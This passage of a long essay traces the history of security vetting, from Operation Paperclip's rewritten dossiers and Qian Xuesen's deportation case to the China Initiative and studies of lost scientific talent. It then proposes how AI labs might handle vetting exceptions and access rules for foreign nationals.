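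Wev had a reasonable case for changing the rule, but the JIOA left it in place and altered the evidence. When a security report described someone as an ardent Nazi, the agency held back the dossier and asked Army intelligence in Europe for a new report, which left out the damaging findings. Hunt writes that in 1948 JIOA officers defied the president's order by "expunging evidence of war crimes and ardent nazism" from the records of the scientists they wanted.

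Klaus's old department and the Justice Department were then deciding cases from files that someone had edited to win approval. An adjudicator who sees only a summary depends on the writer's honesty.

The public learned about the rewriting nearly forty years later. Linda Hunt, a former CNN reporter, obtained Paperclip records under the Freedom of Information Act and compared the early security reports with the later ones. She published the results in April 1985 as "U.S. Cover-up of Nazi Scientists" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (listed in Jacket2's *NASA's Nazis*) and later expanded them into her book. Her tone is prosecutorial, and some of her wider suspicions go beyond her evidence, but both versions of the altered reports survive, so readers can check her account of the changes.

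### Wernher von Braun and Arthur Rudolph

Wernher von Braun led the team that built the V-2, the rocket Germany fired at London and Antwerp. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1937 and the SS in 1940. In September 1947 the American military government in Germany rated him a potential security threat. Five months later a new report on the same past found no derogatory information and concluded that he might not be a threat. He became a legal immigrant in 1949, the year before the government moved to deport Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech.

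Prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built the V-2s in tunnels near Nordhausen. The US Army estimated that at least 20,000 of them died. Von Braun visited the factory, and in an August 1944 letter he described going to the Buchenwald camp to choose skilled prisoners for the work. No court examined his responsibility before he died in 1977. His dossier is missing from the National Archives' Paperclip collection because the government never transferred it.

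Arthur Rudolph had a more direct role, as the factory's production director. HistoryNet quotes his American interrogator's 1945 assessment: "One hundred percent Nazi, dangerous type, security threat." The interrogator suggested interning him, but the Army brought him to Texas. An investigator questioned him there in 1947 for the Army's trial of Dora staff, and he went back to work. Georg Rickhey, another factory official whom Paperclip had brought over, did return to Germany for that trial, and the tribunal acquitted him.

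Rudolph went on to manage the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. Eli Rosenbaum, a law student who had worked at the Justice Department's Nazi-hunting unit, realized what Rudolph's job had been after reading a Dora survivor's memoir and a friendly history of the rocket team. Rudolph left the United States in 1984 after agreeing to give up his citizenship to avoid a court case. He later said he had signed under pressure, and West German prosecutors decided they had too little evidence to charge him. The accusation that he had persecuted prisoners therefore never came to trial.

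His defenders thought thirty years of good service should have settled the matter. General John Medaris, his former commander, saw no justice in bringing charges so late. But the charges came late partly because the government had hidden the grounds for them. In the meantime, witnesses had died or forgotten, and survivors of Dora had watched NASA honor the people who ran the factory. The Justice Department's history of its Nazi-hunting unit, quoted by J. Weekly, concluded that America had become "in some small measure a safe haven for persecutors as well".

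### Supervision and leaks among the recruits

The German rocket engineers at Fort Bliss, Texas, at first lived in near custody. They had entered the country without visas, they needed an escort to leave the post, and censors read their mail. The controls loosened as the engineers became colleagues. In 1949 many of them crossed the border to Ciudad Juárez, collected visas from the American consulate and returned as immigrants.

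No Paperclip recruit is known to have been convicted of spying for the Soviet Union. The known spy in the program was William Whalen, an American Army officer who became director of the JIOA. The FBI arrested him in 1966, and he pleaded guilty to conspiring to give defense information to the Soviets. Hunt wonders whether he placed a Soviet agent among the recruits or helped blackmail those with pasts to hide, but no evidence has emerged that he did either.

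The clean record is mild evidence that the rocket engineers were low security risks. They had careers, families and houses in Alabama, and little sympathy for the Soviet Union. But the record doesn't show whether the JIOA should have altered their files, and doing so made blackmail easier. Nobody can threaten to tell an employer something that is already in its files. Once officers had cleaned up the files, both they and the recruits had something to hide. This danger was probably small, because coercion has rarely been the main motive of known American spies.

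Quality was a bigger problem than espionage. In March 1951 the commandant of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine praised the best of his first Paperclip recruits but wrote that the second group, which arrived in 1949, was generally less competent and would need culling. Hunt describes an extreme case from 1959. Friedrich Wigand, then washing dishes at a hospital in Calgary, wrote to von Braun for a job. Paperclip officials billed him as a top German rocket scientist, but when he reached Alabama he admitted that he had never seen a rocket. The program had started with the few people America could not replace, but by 1959 it was running because an office existed to run it. It did not close until 1962.

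### Whether the rockets required the false files

Defenders of Paperclip can point to its real contribution to the American space program. Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite in 1958. He became the first director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which developed the Saturn V under Rudolph's management. Kurt Debus, another of the Germans, ran the launch center in Florida. Americans would probably have built large rockets without them, but it is hard to believe they would have reached the Moon by 1969.

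Efforts to keep scientists from the Soviets went less well. In *German Scientists* (1950), an internal CIA memo, an official called the effort "almost a complete failure" and named a dozen scientists already in Soviet territory, most of them probably working on atomic energy. One of them, Josef Schintlmeister, came to the American zone of Germany on a recruiting trip, but the Americans had no firm job to offer him. They considered kidnapping him or compromising him in Soviet eyes, and he went back to Russia. The official concluded that border controls would not keep scientists and that only a real offer of decent work would.

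The memo mainly concerns atomic scientists. The Americans did better on rockets, getting von Braun and most of his senior people. The Soviets rounded up many other German rocket specialists in October 1946, learned from them, sent them home in the 1950s and still launched the first satellite with a rocket of their own design. So denying German specialists to the Soviets achieved much less than Wev promised, even in the field where it worked best.

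The benefit of employing the Germans is also separate from the benefit of falsifying their files. Von Braun had been working at Fort Bliss since late 1945 or early 1946, two years before anyone rewrote his report. The Army needed a clean dossier to give him permanent residence, not to put him to work.

Permanence mattered, as the CIA memo suggests. Engineers with families would not have stayed on temporary military contracts indefinitely, and France and Britain were hiring too. But there was an honest way to offer it. In 1949 Congress let the director of the CIA, the attorney general and the commissioner of immigration jointly admit up to 100 people a year in the interest of national security, even if immigration law would otherwise exclude them. The government could have sought a similar exception for von Braun in 1947, but it would have had to tell a few senior officials that he had been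 an SS officer and get their approval despite that.

The strongest objection to making exceptions openly is that the officials entitled to grant them might have refused. In 1947 scientists and Jewish organizations were already protesting against Paperclip, and the president, who had publicly excluded active Nazis, would have been reluctant to approve one. Rudolph is the person they would most likely have rejected. But if someone can be kept only by hiding the facts from the people entitled to decide, those people have in effect refused. Most of the 1,500 recruits would not have needed an exception, if Wev was right that nearly all had joined the Nazi Party only because they had to. A few dozen open decisions would have preserved nearly all of the program's benefit and kept the evidence available to a prosecutor.

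An honest procedure can still lead to a bad choice. The CIA used the 1949 law to admit Mykola Lebed, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whom a Polish court had convicted of helping to plan a minister's murder. But the officials who approved his admission were named in the records, and historians could later find out their reasons.

### Nvidia's chief executive

The government at least kept security files on Oppenheimer and von Braun, but the most powerful people in a private company may have none, because nobody below them is in a position to open one.

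Jensen Huang cofounded and ran Nvidia, whose chips train most frontier AI models. According to America 2.0's *Jensen Huang* (2026), a running tally of the evidence, the *New York Times* reported on October 29, 2026, that US officials suspected an executive close to him of being a Chinese intelligence asset. She had been a senior figure at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company and one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. On November 8, Huang told staff that he had had an affair with her, apologized to his family, and restated his loyalty to America.

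Anonymous officials told the *Times* that the Chinese government had recruited her and that she had been sharing information with Beijing. By mid-November, prosecutors had charged nobody. China called the allegations a groundless smear (Sorace, 2026, *China denies spy plot targeting Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, calls allegations ‘smear’*). Nobody has shown publicly that she was a spy or that Beijing gained anything, and there is no public evidence that Huang gave away secrets.

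Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation the same Sunday into reports that Huang was the "target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to Scripps News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026). The board also said it had no reason to believe that company or national security had been compromised. YAC News' *Nvidia board dismissed national security risks before investigating Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that the board said this before it hired its investigator, the lawyer Joon Kim. The board then accepted Huang's resignation. Its reassurance may turn out to be right, but it can't count as a finding, because directors who had worked with Huang for years gave it before anyone had investigated.

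Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026) cites a *Newsweek* report that President Trump had been briefed on the warnings roughly a year earlier and took no action. Huang kept his access to the White House, and after the news broke, Trump called him "an honorable guy".

Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told *Fortune* that an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen by the time a security officer raises a concern. He advises companies to give other people a way to intervene when the boss won't. At an AI lab, that means the security chief can go to named directors without the chief executive's permission, and the chief executive can't dismiss the security chief alone. The same directors should decide on any exception for the chief executive or a founder. They should hire an outside investigator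 to look into the case before they say anything about the result.

### Rules for exceptions at a lab

For everyone else, a lab can get most of what it needs from a one-page form. Suppose it wants to hire one of the few people in the world who are good at some training method, and the check finds that she holds shares in a startup abroad that a foreign government partly owns. She has disclosed the shares and would rather not sell them. Her future manager wants her to start on Monday.

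The exception should be in writing and begin with the investigator's finding, word for word. Whoever grants the exception can add their disagreement below the finding, but neither they nor anyone else who wants the candidate hired should be able to edit it. Groves's order to clear Oppenheimer was blunt, but it left the adverse reports unchanged. To prevent anyone from having reports rewritten, as the JIOA did, a lab can store them where only the investigators can write to them and keep every version.

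One named person should decide on exceptions, and that person should not run the team doing the hiring or be paid according to its results. The head of security would be biased toward rejection, since nobody blames a security chief for the discovery that a rejected candidate would have made. A senior executive who is responsible for the whole company and has the security chief's written opinion would be closer to Groves's position. The lab should also set a deadline, perhaps five working days, because a slow decision amounts to a refusal when rivals are also hiring.

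The exception should then limit the researcher's access. She could work on her method using small models and one code repository, with no permission to copy weights and no part in projects that overlap with the startup's business. Such limits won't suit every role. Oppenheimer could not have run Los Alamos without knowing about most of its work, so the Army watched him instead. Limiting access is easier at a modern lab, because directing research rarely requires the ability to download the finished model. But access limits can't protect the algorithmic secrets a research leader knows. The better protection there is Pash's second option, training a deputy who could take over, which would also put the lab under less pressure the next time it considers an exception.

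Written exceptions create a legal risk. If the lab rejects another candidate with similar holdings, that person's lawyer may obtain the researcher's form and ask what the difference was. If the difference is that one of them was born in Shanghai, the lab will deservedly be in trouble. Comparing the year's exceptions is an easy way to find out whether managers excuse star researchers more readily than technicians, or some nationalities more readily than others. A long list of exceptions can also show that a rule is wrong. If the lab keeps excusing the same kind of shareholding, it should change its rule on shareholdings for everyone.

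Finally, the exception should expire, in this case after six months, unless the same executive signs again. By then the researcher may have sold the shares, or the lab may have learned to trust her with more. Groves's order, which he justified by the urgency of the bomb, had no end date. It was still the basis of Oppenheimer's clearance when the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947 and had to decide what to do about his unresolved file.

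## What it cost to exclude foreign-born scientists

Qian Xuesen (also spelled Tsien Hsue-shen), like Oppenheimer, got his wartime clearance because someone important wanted him. He came to the United States from China in 1935 on a scholarship, took his doctorate at Caltech under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán, and joined a group of students who were testing rockets. In 1942 the War Department gave von Kármán a secret research contract that was closed to non-citizens. Qian was a Chinese citizen on a student visa that he had to renew every year, but von Kármán staked his own reputation on Qian's loyalty, and the government cleared him in December.

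Qian helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which developed early American missiles. In 1945 the Army gave him the temporary rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. He then wrote seven reports for the study that guided the Air Force's postwar research. By 1949 he was running a new jet propulsion center at Caltech. According to most accounts, he applied for American citizenship around then, although his wife later denied it.

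### The case against Qian

Army intelligence had heard by the early 1940s that Qian might be a communist, but the Army kept him on secret work. On June 6, 1950, two weeks after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs's courier, FBI agents visited him. They said that parties he had attended as a student were meetings of Unit 122, a branch of the Communist Party in Pasadena. The Army withdrew his clearance, although nobody had accused him of doing anything new.

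There was some evidence that Qian had been a communist, but it was thin. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The forgotten 'spy' case of a rocket scientist*, the immigration authorities relied on his friendships with convicted communists and on testimony from two Los Angeles policemen that they had seen his name on a 1938 membership list. One friend, Sidney Weinbaum, was a Caltech chemist who went to prison for perjury after denying his own membership. Godkin's *Lingering Specters* (2020) reports that Liljan Malina, the former wife of a fellow rocket researcher, recalled seeing Qian at Unit 122 meetings. Other survivors of the group insisted that he had never joined. Qian also denied it, and his father-in-law had been a military adviser to Chiang Kai-shek, the communists' enemy in the Chinese civil war. Iris Chang, whose *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995) is the standard biography,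 considered the charge unproved.

Whether or not Qian had joined the Communist Party, the government never charged him with espionage. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox nevertheless wrote in 1999 that allegations of his spying for China "are presumed to be true". The committee drew on Chang's book, and Chang complained that it had reached conclusions her work did not support. Nicholas Rostow, staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, replied that the critics did not know all the classified details. Nobody outside the government can judge his answer unless those details are published.

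### Ordered out and forbidden to leave

Two weeks after losing his clearance, Qian told Caltech that he was going back to China. He told Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, that he had family matters to settle there and planned to come back to the United States. Kimball wanted him to stay. In August, the firm packing Qian's belongings told customs officers that some papers had secrecy markings, and the officers seized the shipment. An agent told reporters that he had found code books, which turned out to be tables of logarithms. Officials at first treated some of the papers as classified, including ones Qian had written himself. According to Chang, a later review found nothing secret in the shipment.

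Immigration officers arrested Qian in September and held him for two weeks, and guards switched on the light through the night. The government then pursued opposite policies. The Immigration and Naturalization Service wanted to deport him as a subversive, and in April 1951 it ruled that it could. Wang's *The Cold War and the Reshaping of Transnational Science in China* explains that he could not leave because the Pentagon and the State Department wanted to keep his knowledge out of China. For more than four years Qian had to stay in Los Angeles County while the FBI followed his family, opened his mail and tapped his telephone. He kept teaching at Caltech and in 1954 published a textbook on automatic control, *Engineering Cybernetics*.

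In 1955 Qian slipped away from his watchers and sent a note asking the Chinese government for help. American and Chinese diplomats began talks in Geneva that August, and the US government wanted China to release captured airmen and civilians. It lifted the ban on Qian's departure on August 4, and he sailed with his family on September 17. Kimball called the affair "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, reportedly said later that getting Qian back was enough to make the long negotiations worthwhile.

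Both policies had a rationale. Qian knew a lot about American missiles, and five years without access to secrets made his knowledge less current. If he had left in August 1950, China would have had him five years sooner, although it was about to enter the Korean War and had no industry that could build his designs. But his general skill as a scientist and organizer did not go out of date, and his treatment turned a man who had probably wanted to become an American into a lasting opponent. He later refused an invitation to visit the United States because the government had not apologized.

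The officials could have revoked Qian's access to military secrets without trying to deport him. Caltech had plenty of unclassified work for him, and he did it for five years. He might still have left, since he had decided to leave before anyone tried to deport him. But Kimball and Caltech's president were working to keep him, and they would have had a better chance if he had not been detained for two weeks.

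### Whether Qian gave China its missiles

People often cite Qian's case as proof that the United States created a rival's missile program by deporting one man. Cole Donovan, a former White House official responsible for research security, writes in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026) that his deportation produced "the strategic situation we find ourselves in today". The timing lends this some support. Qian proposed a missile program to the Chinese government in February 1956, four months after he arrived, and within the year China had a missile institute, which he headed. Wang concludes in *Transnational Science during the Cold War* (2010) that China decided to launch the program in large part because Qian had returned.

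China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one, the R-2. In September 1957 Qian was in a Chinese delegation that discussed the sale of R-2s with Soviet defense officials, according to a Soviet record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry*. Under the agreement that followed, the Soviets supplied missiles, licenses and production documents. China first launched its copy in November 1960, a few months after the Soviets had withdrawn their experts, and kept it in service from 1961 to 1967, according to Air Power Australia's *PLA Ballistic Missiles*. The Federation of American Scientists' *DF-1* describes the R-2 as essentially a modified V-2, so China's first missile derived from von Braun's rocket and owed little to what Qian had learned in Pasadena. Godkin also credits Qian with the Silkworm anti-ship missile, but that was developed from a Soviet design as well.

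Qian mattered more after the Soviets left. China's next missile, the DF-2, failed on its first launch in 1962 and flew successfully in 1964. In 1966 a version of it carried a live nuclear warhead to a test site. Zhang Jinfu, former Communist Party chief at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recalled that Qian had persuaded the academy to develop its own boosters while Soviet help was still coming. Without them, he said, China would have been "at a dead end" when the Soviets broke their agreements. Zhang was praising a national hero, but a Soviet witness also rated Qian highly. After visiting China in 1956, Aleksandr Mikhailov told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that China's returned scientists were as good as Soviet ones, and warned against sending them second-rate advisers.

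Others could have done part of Qian's job. Of the 23 scientists to whom China gave medals in 1999 for its nuclear, missile and satellite programs, nine had returned from abroad between 1949 and 1957, by Wang's count. *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) counts ten who had earned American graduate degrees and returned by 1956. One of them, the nuclear physicist Deng Jiaxian, left the United States voluntarily in 1950. China would almost certainly have built ballistic missiles without Qian, using Soviet blueprints and the work of other returnees. His return probably sped up the program and made it less dependent on Moscow. Historians have estimated how many years espionage saved the Soviet bomb program, but no comparable estimate exists for Qian. One would be harder to make because an organizer's contribution is spread across all his institute's work.

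### The Chinese students of the 1950s

Qian was one of about 5,000 Chinese students and scientists in the United States when the communists won the civil war in 1949. American officials at first hoped that most would return and spread American influence. Hundreds went home, even after China entered the Korean War. Then the government began stopping them from leaving. In September 1951, 21 students sailed for China on the *President Cleveland*. When the ship stopped in Honolulu, immigration officers kept nine of them from reboarding, including Xie Jialin, who had just finished a Stanford doctorate in physics. Others who applied to leave received letters threatening a $5,000 fine or five years in prison if they tried. Roughly 120 people could not leave for years, though nobody had accused them of a crime.

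The government also made it easier for Chinese students to work, and many of those it had detained found jobs and changed their minds about leaving. About 4,000 of the 5,000 stayed for good, including Chen Ning Yang and Tsung-Dao Lee, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1957. Others campaigned for the right to go, and in August 1954 a group of them wrote to Eisenhower that their training had involved "no codes of secrecy". A Chinese government report counted 1,954 people who returned between 1949 and 1958, 1,244 of them from the United States. Later Chinese lists include more than 1,800 from the United States, so the total is uncertain.

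Persecution may not have been the main reason Chinese scientists returned to China. Fu and colleagues traced 1,165 Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 1945 and 1958, and found that 345 (29.6 percent) went back. Underground members of the Chinese Communist Party had helped found the Association of Chinese Scientific Workers to encourage scientists to return. Fu and colleagues compared universities with and without a nearby branch before, during and after the association's active years of 1949 and 1950. An average branch of about 28 members raised a graduate's chance of returning in a given year by 8.3 percentage points, against a usual rate of 5.7 percent. Members in the graduate's own field had the strongest effect.

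Fu and colleagues also tested whether graduates were more likely to return if the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, had investigated someone at their university. The effect was less than one percentage point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This weakens the claim that McCarthyism drove Chinese scientists out in large numbers. But the committee had investigated someone in only about 4 percent of the university-years in the data, and the measure excludes FBI visits, lost clearances and trouble with immigration officers, the problems Qian faced.

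The research also shows that American suspicion had some basis. The association's two successive executive secretaries were secret party members who reported, through a party group, to Zhou Enlai's organization. Most of the roughly 700 members did not know this, and many had joined to get news from home or meet others in their field. An investigator who treated membership as a sign of disloyalty would have been wrong about most of them. The association persuaded people to leave, which was legal until 1951, mostly through newsletters and conversation. It did not steal secrets. A lab worried about foreign recruiters faces the same problem, because a rival can gain from hiring a researcher who takes no files.

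During the Cultural Revolution, the political purge that Mao Zedong began in 1966, many of the returnees were accused of being American agents and severely punished.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018, Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative, a Justice Department program to prosecute trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage for China's benefit. It also targeted what officials called "non-traditional collectors", researchers and students who might pass technology to China.

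The Justice Department had evidence of a real problem. It said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. These figures cover only the cases prosecutors chose to bring, so they don't measure how much theft China was responsible for. But some of the cases were strong. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting its engineers to China to give talks. American agents arranged for him to travel to Belgium, where police arrested him. A jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

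The Justice Department never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so MIT Technology Review built its own database. The results, published in December 2021, covered 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because many others were in China and unlikely ever to stand trial. Of the 148 individuals charged, 130, or 88 percent, were of Chinese heritage.

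That share doesn't prove that prosecutors were biased, since a program aimed at people working for the Chinese state would mostly find people with ties to China. A proper test would compare how prosecutors treated people who had done the same thing. Andrew Kim, a law professor, came closer to such a test in a 2018 study of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2015. Using names to infer ethnicity, he estimated that about one in five Asian defendants was never proved guilty of a serious crime, roughly twice the rate for others. His sample was small and predates the initiative.

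The academic cases did the program the most damage. Most accused a researcher of deceiving an American funding agency about a Chinese post or grant, without alleging that the researcher had given away secrets.

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was accused of concealing a part-time post in Beijing from NASA. An FBI agent admitted at his trial that he had used false information to put Hu on a no-fly list. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him.
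- Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was arrested in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped the case a year later, after officials at the Energy Department said its forms had not required him to disclose the ties in question.
- Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted on four counts in April 2022. The trial judge threw out three of them, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.
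- Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted in December 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese talent program and of tax offenses. He served two days in jail and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen.

Lieber's case shows that some researchers did hide significant payments. Donovan, who supports penalties for concealment, acknowledges that prosecutors struggled to prove in court that concealment amounted to espionage. He also points out that when an agency refuses to fund a researcher with foreign ties, the researcher still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere.

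Matthew Olsen, who ran the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after a three-month review. He said he had found no sign that bias had influenced any decision, and that the threat from China justified the department's attention. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had fed a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard in cases involving people with ties to China. He also cited the chilling effect on scientists whom the United States needed. The department replaced the program with a strategy covering several hostile governments, and his division took closer control of academic cases.

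### What the studies of talent loss found

The most direct evidence of that chilling effect comes from surveys. In 2021 Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona, with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, surveyed 1,949 scientists at 83 American universities. About 51 percent of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12 percent of the others. Among noncitizens, 42 percent of those of Chinese descent said FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay, compared with 7 percent of the others.

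A second survey, which Yu Xie and colleagues published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, covered 1,304 professors of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now avoided applying for them. The Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, ran the survey, and worried professors may have been more likely to answer. Those who had thought about leaving will not necessarily go.

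Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in America, and found that nearly 20,000 of them left between 2010 and 2021. Departures were about 75 percent higher after 2018 than before, and by the end of the period about two thirds of those who left were moving to China. The China Initiative can't account for all of this. The number of Chinese scientists in America had been growing, which would increase departures even if each person's chance of leaving stayed the same. Chinese universities were also offering better jobs, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans.

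Other researchers have used comparison groups to separate the effect of government suspicion from these trends. From 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, asked universities about staff who might have undisclosed foreign ties. By early 2023, according to the journal *Science*, it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 81 percent of whom were Asian, and 103 had lost their jobs. Ruixue Jia and colleagues studied the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021, comparing those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive than the second, especially after accounting for citations. The gap was larger in fields that had depended more on NIH money. Nearly all of these scientists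 were never investigated, so most of the lost output came from people who had not been accused of anything.

Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues studied students as well as working scientists in a 2024 paper. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay. They tended to choose other English-speaking countries instead. Rising hostility also appeared to reduce the output of ethnically Chinese scientists in America by 2 to 6 percent. These effects are much smaller than the surveys might suggest, and most of the 61 percent who had thought about leaving stayed but got somewhat less done.

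Research on the McCarthy era also found harm to people who were not accused. In the spring of 1955, interviewers for the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Wagner Thielens questioned 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges. Almost half showed signs of apprehension about what they could safely say or teach. The economists Hui Ren Tan and Tianyi Wang studied Hollywood, where records of who worked on which film make the effects easier to trace. They found that actors and screenwriters accused of communist ties had career setbacks, and that filmmakers who had not been accused began to avoid progressive subjects. Neither study measured scientific output. Together with the finding about Chinese graduates, they suggest that McCarthyism changed what people said and worked on more than where they lived.

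The strongest reason to care about losing foreign scientists is that a country, or a company, may lose more than their own work. The evidence comes from the 1930s, when Jewish chemists fled Germany for the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared these chemists' research fields with those of German chemists who did not move there. After 1933, American patents in the émigrés' fields rose by 31 percent, mostly because the émigrés attracted other inventors to their subjects.

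### Departures from AI labs

AI labs have more to lose from this kind of suspicion than most employers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. In 2025, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace checked on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one.

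Public evidence of losses at particular labs is limited to a few people. The clearest case is Shunyu Yao, a physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in September 2025 after about a year. (A different researcher with the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) In a blog post that October, Yao wrote that about 40 percent of his reason for leaving was his strong disagreement with what he called Anthropic's anti-China statements. In early September, before he left, the company had barred firms majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models and had described China as an adversary. Yao thought most of his colleagues did not share that view, but did not see how he could stay. He did not disclose his other reasons because they involved internal information.

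Yao objected to how Anthropic talked about his country of origin. No vetting rule drove him out, and nobody had accused him of anything. His departure is therefore a poor example of the losses caused by background checks, but it suggests that a lab can lose people through its public language as well as its access rules. Anthropic also had reasons for its policy that don't depend on employees' feelings, such as keeping its models from helping the Chinese military. When Yao moved to DeepMind, Anthropic lost a researcher to a direct competitor, but the United States lost nothing because he went to another American company.

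Donovan also lists the departure of Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI who had lived in the United States for twelve years. The government refused Chen a green card in April 2025, and Chen planned to work remotely from Vancouver. A colleague later said that a paperwork mistake might have caused the refusal. If so, it had nothing to do with security, but it still meant that someone working on advanced models had to do so from another country.

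China's AI industry depends less on returnees than its missile program did. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of 201 researchers who had worked on papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had any American experience. An American lab that drives away a Chinese researcher today is therefore unlikely to give China a whole program, which is what Kimball feared in Qian's case. But China may still gain a valuable algorithmic secret the researcher remembers, or the judgment of someone who knows which experiments failed.

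Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and 380 of them come from China, in line with MacroPolo's figure. If a clumsy security program reduced their output by the 2 to 6 percent that Flynn and colleagues measured, the lab would lose the work of between 8 and 23 full-time researchers every year. This is a rough estimate, because Flynn and colleagues measured the effect of the national climate, and one company's rules might have a smaller or larger effect. A lab could reasonably accept this loss for a measure that was likely to stop the theft of its model weights. The loss would be harder to justify for a rule that treated all 380 as suspects, since Herbig's records of American spies give no reason to think that birthplace identifies thieves.

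A lab can also measure some of the loss from its own records of who turned down offers, who resigned, and how long each person waited for access. If Chinese-born researchers start refusing offers more often than others after a new rule takes effect, that is a warning, although a single lab hires too few people for small differences to mean much. People who never apply will not appear in these records, so someone outside the company would have to ask them, as Lee and Li did with university scientists.

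## Setting access rules for foreign nationals at an AI lab

No frontier lab has published the number of foreign nationals on its staff, so estimates have to rely on figures for the wider field. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Khawam and Schnabel. MacroPolo's figure of 38 percent from China is narrower because it covers only researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and determines origin by undergraduate degree.

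Neither figure measures how many people an access rule would affect. CSET's 70 percent includes Americans who studied abroad and immigrants who became citizens decades ago. MacroPolo classifies researchers by where they went to college, so it counts a US citizen who graduated in Beijing as Chinese and a Chinese citizen who graduated in Ohio as American. Most export rules apply to foreign persons, a category that excludes green card holders. Annual per-country limits make applicants born in India and China wait longest for a green card, so birthplace partly determines how long an immigrant remains a foreign person.

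### The argument for barring some nationalities

In January 2026 eleven senators, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received approval to work there in fiscal year 2024, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). The senators argued that Chinese law requires citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that the department cannot vet so many applicants while China hides their ties to the Communist Party.

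The limits of vetting are a stronger argument for access rules than a general suspicion of foreigners. Vetting examines a person's past, and someone who gives in to a threat next year may have an honest past. An American investigator also can't interview a candidate's old neighbors in Chengdu, and the local police and employment records belong to the government the check is supposed to guard against. The British had a similar problem with Fuchs, because the damaging report about him came from the Gestapo.

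*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, cites former intelligence officials who say the pressure starts with small punishments, such as limits on a relative's health care or career, and can escalate to seizing property, imprisoning relatives and intimidating people on American soil. One former official described a power cut in Berkeley that left Chinese students in a dormitory terrified because they had missed a compulsory check-in. The story passed through several people before reaching the report, and it doesn't indicate how many students had to check in.

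PERSEREC's data can't show that the danger of coercion is small for foreign nationals. Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209 spies in the dataset, but all of them were American citizens, who are mostly less exposed to such threats than Chinese citizens with parents in China.

The debate over the national laboratories began before the senators' letter. At a February 2025 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025), former under secretary of energy Paul Dabbar proposed extending a ban on nationals of adversary countries at the three nuclear weapons laboratories to all 17 national laboratories. When he took office, Dabbar had been shocked to learn that department policy let its researchers also work for China. His remedy then was to ban participation in foreign talent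 programs, a rule about conduct that applied to everyone.

### What a nationality rule misses

Harris and Harris also report that Chinese officials pressure American citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China. If so, the risk comes from having people or assets within Beijing's reach, and citizenship is a poor measure of that. Their recommendation, which differs from the senators', is that the government find a way to vet, clear and hire foreign researchers, perhaps by expanding Limited Access Authorizations, which let selected non-citizens see some classified information.

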